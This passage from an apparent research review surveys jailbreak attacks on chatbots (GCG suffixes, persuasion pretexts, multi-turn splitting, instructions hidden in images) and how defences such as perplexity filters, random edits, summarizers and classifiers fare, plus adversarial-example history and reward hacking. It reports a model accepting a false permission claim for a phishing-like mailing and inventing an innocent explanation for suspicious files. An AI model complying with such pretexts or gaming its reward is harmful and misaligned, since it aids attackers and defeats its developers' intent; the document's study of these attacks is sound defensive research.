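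Alon and Kamfonas reduced false positives by training a classifier on both perplexity and length. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a request and a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test data, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which looked like ordinary text on both measures.

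An attacker who knows about the filter can make GCG search for suffixes that are fluent as well as effective. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that GCG had trouble finding suffixes that were both. GCG's more fluent suffixes nearly always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% got past one that scored the prompt in short stretches.

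Scoring short stretches helps because perplexity is an average. If a request has 80 tokens with a perplexity of 20, and a suffix has 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt scores only

20^0.8 × 10,000^0.2 ≈ 69

which is unremarkable. A filter that looked at the last 20 tokens alone would see the 10,000.

According to Boreiko and colleagues, perplexity filters are now so well established that new attacks must, in practice, have low perplexity. But these filters do little against attacks that are already fluent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that when Google tested a perplexity filter on prompt injections, the filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on readable messages.

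### Making random edits

The second figure comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. They noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. GCG chooses each token for its exact effect in combination with the others, and changing a character usually changes the token. Without edits, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, the rate fell below 1% for at least some kinds of edit. (The paper's text credits inserting characters or overwriting a continuous patch, while a caption credits replacing scattered characters.)

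A defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt. It makes several copies, changes a different random selection of characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the user gets one of the answers from the majority. If each edited copy has a probability α of producing a safe answer, the probability that at least half of *N* copies do so is

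Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N*−*t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.2, it works 3.3% of the time. The vote exaggerates whichever result is already more likely, so it only protects the model if the edits usually break the attack.

The edits usually break GCG suffixes. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. Robey and colleagues also tried to build suffixes that would survive the edits, but these did no better than ordinary ones. However, ten copies take ten times as much computing, and the edits make ordinary questions harder to answer. On one reasoning test, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. A variation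 that answers the unedited prompt whenever the vote is safe avoided most of this loss.

SmoothLLM also halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. This is surprising if the defence relies only on the attack being gibberish. One possible reason is that PAIR keeps rewriting a prompt until it works once, so some of its prompts may only just succeed and could fail after a slight change or on another try. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection that character edits give against PAIR as moderate.

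### The same defences against fluent jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on fluent jailbreaks only. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts used role-play, personas, hypothetical scenarios or rewording. Without a defence, the average success rate was 13.3%. The prompts succeeded 56% of the time on Granite 4.1 and 24% on Phi-4, while the other four models refused every prompt.

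The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records (600 combinations of prompt and model, each at five thresholds). With random edits, the average attack success rate was 15.2%, slightly higher than with no defence. A third defence deletes text from the end of a prompt to expose the harmful request. Attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time whether it deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it, presumably because a role-play has no separate suffix to delete. When the defence paraphrased the prompt several times and took a vote, the rate was 16.0%, which makes sense because a good paraphrase preserves the persuasive story.

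According to the audit, defences can also make models less safe. Random edits raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, though this result deserves little weight.

Phi-4's rate also fell to 11% in the runs with the perplexity filter, although the filter never detected anything. A secondary token check may explain part of the drop, but changes of this size could easily be noise.

Attacks spread over several messages succeeded much more often. In 6,000 conversations that split a harmful goal across four turns, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its four-turn conversations. A monitor that reread the whole conversation after every turn flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the other conversations. Its designers had reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own test set.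 Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of its decision rule, so another version might do better.

The audit didn't run GCG, so its evidence that these defences stop suffixes comes from the earlier papers. It also groups PAIR with GCG as an attack that leaves unusual text, but PAIR's prompts are fluent, and the two figures the audit cites apply only to GCG.

### Removing the persuasion

Zeng and colleagues tried a wider range of defences against their persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs), and tested some of them on GCG as well. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness marked out of ten:

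| Defence | PAP, Llama 2 | PAP, GPT-3.5 | PAP, GPT-4 | GCG, GPT-3.5 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 86% | 8.97 |
| Insert random characters | 92% | 88% | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| Replace random characters | 92% | 76% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | not tested | 7.99 |
| Break words into unusual tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% | not tested | 8.75 |
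| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 0% | 8.85 |
| Summarize with GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 8% | 6.51 |
| Summarize with a trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 6.65 |

Random edits made no difference on Llama 2 and little on the GPT models. Paraphrasing helped more than it did in the audit, perhaps because it removes some of the emphasis that a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) depends on.

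The trained summarizer was by far the most effective defence. It reduces a prompt to its central request and passes only that to the chatbot, which refuses it as it would the plain version. It also stops suffixes, because the summary leaves out the gibberish. But Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs of PAPs and plain requests from their earlier experiment, which gave it an advantage against PAPs of the same kind. They didn't test it on PAPs written to survive summarizing.

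The summarizer also made GPT-4 much less useful, because it can't distinguish a false pretext from a true explanation and removes both. Honest users often need the chatbot to know details that look like framing, such as a medical condition or the style of a story.

The system prompt is a more interesting result because it leaves the attack's text unchanged. It tells the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. Adding it cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0% and hardly affected usefulness. On Llama 2, the rate fell from 16% to 4%, or from eight requests to two, and GCG had never worked on GPT-4. The evidence that an instruction about persuasion stops suffixes therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test a neutral system prompt of the same length. Suffixes are fragile, so any new text before the request might have disrupted them.

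### Classifiers for requests and answers

Trained classifiers look for harmful meaning rather than odd text. An input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. A pretext that fools the chatbot can also fool an input classifier. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed most of the successful persuasion prompts.

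An output classifier should be harder to fool, because a dangerous answer contains the same information however the user obtained it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 as an output classifier on 13 models, against three kinds of suffix, including one based on GCG. The classifier blocked between 52% and 56% of the answers for each kind, and the success rate for the GCG suffixes fell from 64.7% to 8.5%. The similar block rates suggest that the style of the suffix didn't matter. The experiment didn't include persuasion, and the audit by Pratap and colleagues left out output classifiers, so neither shows how well an output classifier works against a pretext.

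The strongest tests of input classifiers involve prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, four of them classifiers. They argue that a defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how it works and changes the attack accordingly. In the original tests, which often used a fixed list of old attacks, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

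For the classifiers, the researchers used an automated search in which a language model rewrote the attack in response to feedback. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent under attack:

| Classifier | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
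| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but it failed against the search most of the time. It also blocked so much harmless material that the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Many of the successful attacks resembled routine office messages, such as a note about a company policy. A classifier can't reliably block such messages without also blocking real ones. Chatbots have the same difficulty telling a plausible pretext from a genuine reason.

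The classifiers gave some protection. On GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 49%. Nasr and colleagues recommend classifiers as one layer of protection that can stop careless attackers. In their tests, the search could use the classifier's confidence score, which a company can hide from attackers.

### Human testers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with prize money, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the same defences. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each.

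That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Individual results were closer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, the people also needed far fewer attempts than the search to find their first success.

The experiment doesn't compare people with GCG, because its search wrote attacks in ordinary language and used no gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Yet their gradient attack on one jailbreak defence, a protective prompt called RPO, succeeded 96% of the time. Another automated method, which trained a language model to write better attacks, reached 98%, and one of its successful prompts used a spy story as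 a pretext. Gradient attacks can therefore still work very well for an attacker with the necessary access, but an automated search that can write sentences may find the same tricks as a person.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, also found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). In one operation, the team got a model to take part in a simulated telephone scam by telling it that nobody would be harmed. In another, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture.

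Bullwinkel and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Gradient methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. An attacker may also find it easier to exploit other parts of a product than the model itself. These reasons come from experience, not a controlled comparison, so they don't include success rates for the two approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes.

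### What criminals type

Better evidence about real attackers comes from their own records. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, examines prompt histories and other files from hackers who used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally left the files exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

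Talos found that most of the time, hackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Claims to own the equipment under attack were especially common. Other hackers described the work as a security competition or part of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. Some divided a task into harmless-looking parts, used neutral words for hostile actions, or stored a general claim of authorization in the tool's memory so that they wouldn't have to repeat it. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

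An unsupported pretext may be enough to persuade a model. In one case, a user wanted to send misleading account notices to millions of email addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the user's own website. The model accepted this without evidence and decided that the ethical problem had disappeared. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

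Models refused in some of the other cases. Several asked for proof of authorization, and one stopped helping a user build tools to overload websites, but only after supplying a basic version. Talos doesn't report how often each approach succeeded or what happened when users made the same request without claiming permission, so some of the requests might have worked without the claim.

Google Cloud has described similar behaviour by a hacking group it calls UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented scenarios to support its requests. The security company Bitsight found that jailbreak prompts from 2023 are still circulating, including on a criminal forum.

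We can't infer from the Talos logs what all attackers do, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may use other methods. The logs also concern computer security, where a claim of permission is unusually plausible because a professional tester and a criminal may need exactly the same program. An output classifier therefore can't determine from the answer whether the request is legitimate. The same claim would probably be much less effective in a request for a weapon.

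Most of the hackers also used closed models, whose gradients they couldn't compute. The absence of suffixes from their logs therefore shows only that these attackers managed without them, not that suffixes are ineffective. Attackers who have a model's weights may not need suffixes either. One hacker in the Talos report responded to refusals by switching to an uncensored model, which complied. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the refusals out of an open model takes little compute. The remaining use for suffixes is transferring them to closed models, but that transfer has become unreliable.

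## What adversarial-robustness research had predicted

By the end of 2022, research on adversarial examples gave good reasons to expect something like the adversarial suffix, but almost no reason to expect that a story about a grandmother would work as a jailbreak. A smaller group of researchers had argued that real attackers would ignore gradients and use whatever method was easiest. They were right about how most people would attack chatbots, but they didn't foresee persuasion either.

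### Small changes to images

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) traces research on attacks against machine-learning systems back to studies of simple spam filters in 2004 and 2005. Spammers didn't need mathematics to beat such filters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions the common trick of misspelling words that filters associated with spam.

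The discovery of 2013 was that the change could be too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image *x* that a classifier *f* labelled correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the change *r* that would

minimize ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

where ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the change. They introduced the term "adversarial example" for the result. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the classifier took every altered image for an ostrich, although a person could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first observation of the effect.

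Random changes to an input are far less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small neural networks to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network. With noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a network got about half of them right. An attacker therefore has to search for a change that works, and testers who try only random inputs could easily miss the problem.

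The altered images also fooled networks they weren't made for, including some trained on a completely different set of digits. But the error rates they caused in those networks ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. A reader of these results would have expected attacks to transfer between models, but not reliably.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single gradient step, which caused a digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. The step was fast enough that they could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. This defence cut the error rate to 17.9%, but when the improved model was wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average. They compared classifiers with this weakness to a "Potemkin village", because such classifiers do well on ordinary images without having learned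 the concepts behind the labels. The comparison also suits refusal training that mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

Many later defences failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of the nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Some defences had only made the gradients less useful to an attacker, so a better search could still find adversarial examples.

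### Unrecognizable images and patterns people don't notice

A suffix doesn't look like anything recognizable, so it is closer to the images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) than to the altered panda, which still looks like a panda. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved these images by making random changes and keeping whichever versions a classifier scored highest for some category. Within 50 generations, they had images resembling television static that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

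Evolving images pixel by pixel worked less well on a classifier with 1,000 categories of photograph. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. The researchers then evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, and the median rose to 88% in a quarter of the time. Most of the results were abstract designs rather than the recognizable pictures the researchers had hoped for, because the search selected images only by the classifier's score.

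Some of the designs did contain traces of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a later experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. The readable fragments in some GCG suffixes are similar to these traces.

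Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the classifiers to recognize fooling images as a separate category. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, because evolution still produced new fooling images each time. For photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%, probably because the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The researchers also suggested using a model to estimate how probable an image is and distrusting the labels of improbable images, but the image models of 2014 weren't good enough to test this. Perplexity filters apply the same idea to text, and Alon and Kamfonas tried one on GCG suffixes nine years later.

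It was still unclear why independently trained models should make the same strange mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the models had learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly some feature is present in image *x*. The feature is useful if

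average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

which means that it tends to point to the correct animal. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.

Suppose ear shape has an average of 0.5 and no allowed change can lower it by more than 0.1. Ear shape is then robust, because its average stays at 0.4 or above. A faint texture in the fur has an average of 0.3, but tiny pixel changes can lower that by 0.8, to −0.5, so the texture points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use the texture as readily as ear shape.

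To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that a classifier gave them a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting data set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. A new classifier trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about the chosen category. This would also explain transfer, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same invisible patterns.

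The theory doesn't cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights rather than a pattern in the data. There is little reason to expect such examples to transfer to other models. If both kinds of example exist in language models, some suffixes should work on many models and others only on the model they were built for, which is what researchers later found.

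### From pixels to words

HotFlip brought the gradient method to text. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news stories by topic. They used the gradient to estimate how much each possible single-character replacement would increase the classifier's error. GCG uses essentially the same calculation to make its shortlists, with tokens in place of characters. For more than 90% of stories, changing at most 10% of the characters made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. People sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% compared with 87.5%).

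Attacks that replaced whole words were more difficult. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its verdict, so a changed verdict doesn't show a flaw. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with nearly the same meaning, and found 41 successful examples, about 2% of the reviews they tried.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and put extra words in front of it. They wanted one short string, called a trigger, that would work on any input. The search begins with a repeated filler word such as "the" and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose replacements. It tries to minimize

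average over texts *t* of loss(target, trigger + *t*)

so a replacement is good only if it helps across a whole batch of texts. Three unrelated words reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Adding the single word "nobody" made it mark 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. In the training data, no word was more strongly associated with contradictions, so the model had learned a shortcut much like the fur texture, although one that people can understand.

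The attack on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, came closest to an adversarial suffix. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a trigger that made GPT-2 likely to produce similar text. They found a nonsensical string of six tokens. With this string as the prompt, 63 of 100 GPT-2 samples contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with only 2 of 100 when the prompt was the trigger's most suggestive word alone. The full string also worked in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large.

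This trigger is the suffix's closest predecessor. In both cases, an algorithm uses gradients to find a meaningless string that works on many inputs, and sometimes on other models, when added to otherwise unchanged text. In an attack on question-answering models, searching on two models at once usually improved transfer to others, and Zou and colleagues later found the same for suffixes. Deleting tokens from one trigger raised its success rate on a different model from 49.7% to 72.9%, which suggests that the search had overfitted to the first model.

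The GPT-2 trigger also differs from an adversarial suffix in two important ways. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the trigger only had to steer a model that would have continued almost any text, while a suffix has to overcome training against the answer the attacker wants. The trigger also determined the subject of the output, whereas a suffix leaves that to the request, which makes it far more useful to an attacker.

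Wallace and colleagues warned that universal triggers "drastically lower the barrier of entry", because one expert could find a string and anybody could copy it. Jailbreaks did spread this way, but people mostly copied handwritten stories and personas.

A year later Wallace was part of the team behind *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), GCG's immediate predecessor. *AutoPrompt* used a similar search to find out what facts and skills a language model had picked up in training, rather than to attack it. The prompts it found got more accurate facts from the models than prompts written by people, an early sign that plain language isn't always the most effective way to get something out of a model.

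### A visible attack with no size limit

A suffix doesn't fit the original definition of an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the input that worked, and most later papers strictly limited its size. A suffix can be twenty tokens of obvious junk. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) treated this as a weakness of triggers, since people can easily spot meaningless words.

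Hiding the change hardly matters for a jailbreak, because the attacker types the suffix and nobody else has to be fooled. The limit on the size of the change was also meant to keep the correct answer the same. Zou and colleagues point out that this isn't a problem for attacks on refusal. In principle, no added text should make a chatbot produce harmful content, so any string that succeeds has exposed a fault.

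That argument works for gibberish but not for every pretext, because a true explanation, unlike stray brackets, can sometimes make a dangerous request acceptable. Similarly, changing "good" to "bad" in a review changes its meaning. When a chatbot responds differently to a user who claims to be a nurse, it may be making a mistake or doing what its developers intended. Research on adversarial examples had mostly avoided this difficulty by studying changes that couldn't affect the right answer.

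Gilmer and colleagues borrowed a broader definition from an earlier account by Goodfellow, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. Both the suffix and the grandmother story are adversarial examples by that definition, but few of the papers before 2023 studied anything resembling the story.

### The failed attacks of June 2023

Nearly all the parts of GCG existed by 2020, yet in June 2023 the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried still nearly always failed on Vicuna. Models without refusal training were much easier targets. The stronger attack made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase 84% of the time, and succeeded 61% of the time on a chat model without safety training. From these results alone, one might have concluded that refusal training defended well against adversarial examples.

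Carlini and colleagues concluded the opposite, partly because the same attacks had missed solutions known to exist. They conjectured that a better search over text would break aligned models too. GCG confirmed this the following month. Carlini and his colleague Milad Nasr co-wrote the GCG paper.

Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had built their attack sooner, since it adds so little to earlier methods. They suggest that researchers were used to attacking text classifiers, where the hard part was keeping the meaning of the text the same. HotFlip produced only 41 word-level examples, which shows how much that requirement restricted an attack. Fooling a classifier with junk text hardly counts as breaking it, so there was little interest in attacks that produced junk. Zou and colleagues add that, until shortly before their paper, language models hadn't been capable enough for anyone to want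 harmful answers from them.

Zou and colleagues' own results suggest that earlier attacks also had the wrong target. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG when the target was a reply that opened by agreeing to the request, but it usually failed when the target was one exact harmful string. Carlini and colleagues had also tried to elicit particular words. With a better target, AutoPrompt, which was already three years old, would therefore have been enough for Vicuna, though not for Llama 2.

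A gradient attack also needs a chatbot with public weights and refusal training. Vicuna came out only in March 2023, four months before GCG.

### Researchers who expected simpler attacks

Some researchers had doubted for years that attackers would bother with such methods. Gilmer and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow, reviewed the literature on defending against small changes and looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change nobody could notice, but found no convincing example. Several papers had warned that subtle stickers could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

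The real attacks that adversarial-robustness researchers found were crude. People who streamed boxing matches illegally got past copyright detectors by cropping the video or filming a television screen. Spammers sent their advertisements as images. Users of Not Hotdog, an app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog, fooled it with ordinary objects and a dachshund in a costume.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against tiny changes can be useless against large ones. The best defence of the time for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits perfectly readable, the defended model got every image wrong. They then drew a random straight line across each image, which required no information about the model and produced an error within six attempts half the time.

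They wrote that human defenders "can also be deceived by data supplied by an adversary", and gave camouflage and disguises as examples. In one of their scenarios, an intruder has to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard, and would prefer a disguise that fools both. The intruder has to make the guard believe a false story but only has to make the camera misread a face. This distinction made sense in 2018, because the output of a program that sorts photographs doesn't depend on who is asking or why, so an attacker gained nothing by lying about it. A chatbot's response can depend on the user's stated purpose, so lying about that purpose can now help an attacker.

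*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, states the sceptical view in its title. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the paper came from a collaboration between universities and industry that couldn't identify a single attacker who had used gradients against a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, arguing that attackers of these systems can't see the model's gradients and usually can't send it test queries, so blind, simple changes are more practical.

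This evidence is incomplete, because an attacker who used gradients successfully might never be caught or described in public. The logs that Cisco Talos published in August 2026 fill a little of the gap, since they show hackers using claims of permission and no suffixes. GCG's success in a laboratory also doesn't contradict the slogan, which is about what attackers choose to do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection by considering an attacker who runs a search like GCG's but picks the changes at random. In the small experiment by Hofer and colleagues, random swaps did at least as well as gradients, so an attacker who doesn't compute gradients might still find a gibberish suffix that works.

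### People who tested chatbots by talking to them

Chatbot developers had meanwhile begun to pay people to attack their systems in conversation. In an early version, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues built a classifier to detect offensive messages, asked people to write offensive messages that it would miss, trained it on those messages and repeated the process. The messages that got through contained less swearing than earlier data sets. They were offensive because they used "figurative language" or negation, or required "more world knowledge". These attacks relied on meaning rather than on spelling changes like HotFlip's.

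The target in that experiment was still a classifier. Xu and colleagues, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), had people talk to the chatbot itself and try to "adversarially goad it into replying in an unsafe manner". Of all the work before 2022 described here, this is the closest to a persuasion jailbreak, because the attacker uses ordinary conversation to provoke the chatbot, as one might provoke a person. But the testers were after offensive remarks rather than information the chatbot had learned to withhold, so they had less need for a pretext.

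In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did this on a much larger scale at Anthropic, collecting 38,961 attacks by people on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they got larger. The other types, including plain language models and models only instructed to be harmless, showed no such trend.

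Persuasion has proved more durable than this suggested, at least for the borderline requests that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have expected conversational attacks to gradually stop working as larger models with better training resisted human testers.

By June 2023 jailbreaks were common, and Carlini and colleagues described how people had already been able to "social engineer" chatbots. In their example, a user claimed to be a researcher and asked ChatGPT for samples of what a language model shouldn't say. They said such anecdotes were difficult to study scientifically, and turned to adversarial examples partly because researchers in that field had been developing methods for ten years.

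### How the predictions turned out

The table scores each line of work on six predictions. "Yes" means the work predicted or demonstrated the point, "partly" means it gave some support or mixed evidence, and a dash means it offered little or nothing on the point. *AutoPrompt* is missing because it wasn't about attacks.

| Line of work | Unreadable form | One attack for many inputs | Transfer | Patches fail | Cheap human attacks | Human-like persuasion |
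|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny image changes (Szegedy and colleagues; Goodfellow and colleagues) | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Unrecognizable images (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Invisible patterns (Ilyas and colleagues) | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
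| Attacks on aligned models, June 2023 (Carlini and colleagues) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What attackers would bother to do (Gilmer and colleagues; Apruzzese and colleagues) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Human testing (Dinan and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Ganguli and colleagues) | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **What happened** | Yes, for suffixes | Yes | Unreliable | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

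The two "partly" scores for persuasion are generous, because goading is only one form of pressure and Carlini and colleagues wrote after persuasion jailbreaks had appeared. None of this work predicted that appeals to authority, family ties or earlier commitments would make a chatbot more likely to comply.

Gradient-found suffixes have transferred between models less well than adversarial-robustness research had predicted. In 2014, about a fifth of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for one classifier got the same label from another classifier with a different design. But GCG strings found on a small open model have almost never worked on the leading commercial models.

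By 2025, research on image models had correctly predicted how language-model defences would fare, but not which attack methods would work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat most of the defences they tried, much as attacks had beaten the image defences of 2018, but they considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

Detectors are another area where text has differed from images. In 2023 Zou and colleagues noted that every detector of adversarial images had failed, because an attacker could fool the detector and the classifier together as easily as the classifier alone. They expected the same for text, but perplexity filters have been harder for GCG to evade, probably because it can only swap whole tokens and can't make the tiny adjustments possible with pixels.

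## What writing on optimizers and loopholes had predicted

Writers on AI risk had a more general reason to expect jailbreaks. They argued that a strong optimizer with an imperfect target will find solutions that nobody intended, and that blocking one solution usually leaves a similar one open. (An optimizer is any process that searches for a possibility that scores well, such as a training algorithm or a chess program.) This argument predicts adversarial suffixes quite well, but it is less useful for the grandmother story, which users found with very little searching.

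### Solutions nobody intended

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such solutions "perverse instantiations". Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* discusses one of his examples, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles. An AI capable of this would presumably know what its programmers had meant. But according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom argues that this knowledge wouldn't help, because the AI's goal would still be smiles. The programmers might never have thought of paralysis, and Danaher's summary for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, attributes such oversights to human biases and filters, which an AI may lack.

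Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that the problem doesn't depend on superintelligence. Their main example is a cleaning robot that learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If it earns the reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns the reward for cleaning, it might make messes to clean up. Designers who noticed that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach might reward the robot for using bleach, and it might then pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking.

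Amodei and colleagues also connected reward hacking with adversarial examples. Designers can't easily write a formula for an abstract goal, so they may train a neural network to give out the reward instead. Such a network has weak spots, and a robot searching for high rewards may find them. Amodei and colleagues therefore described adversarial examples as "just one manifestation of reward hacking", seven years before GCG.

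*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 real cases in which an AI system met the literal terms of its task without doing what its designers intended. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. If both blocks are 3 centimetres tall, stacking them correctly puts that face 3 centimetres above the table. The robot instead turned the red block upside down, which is much easier and puts the face at the same height.

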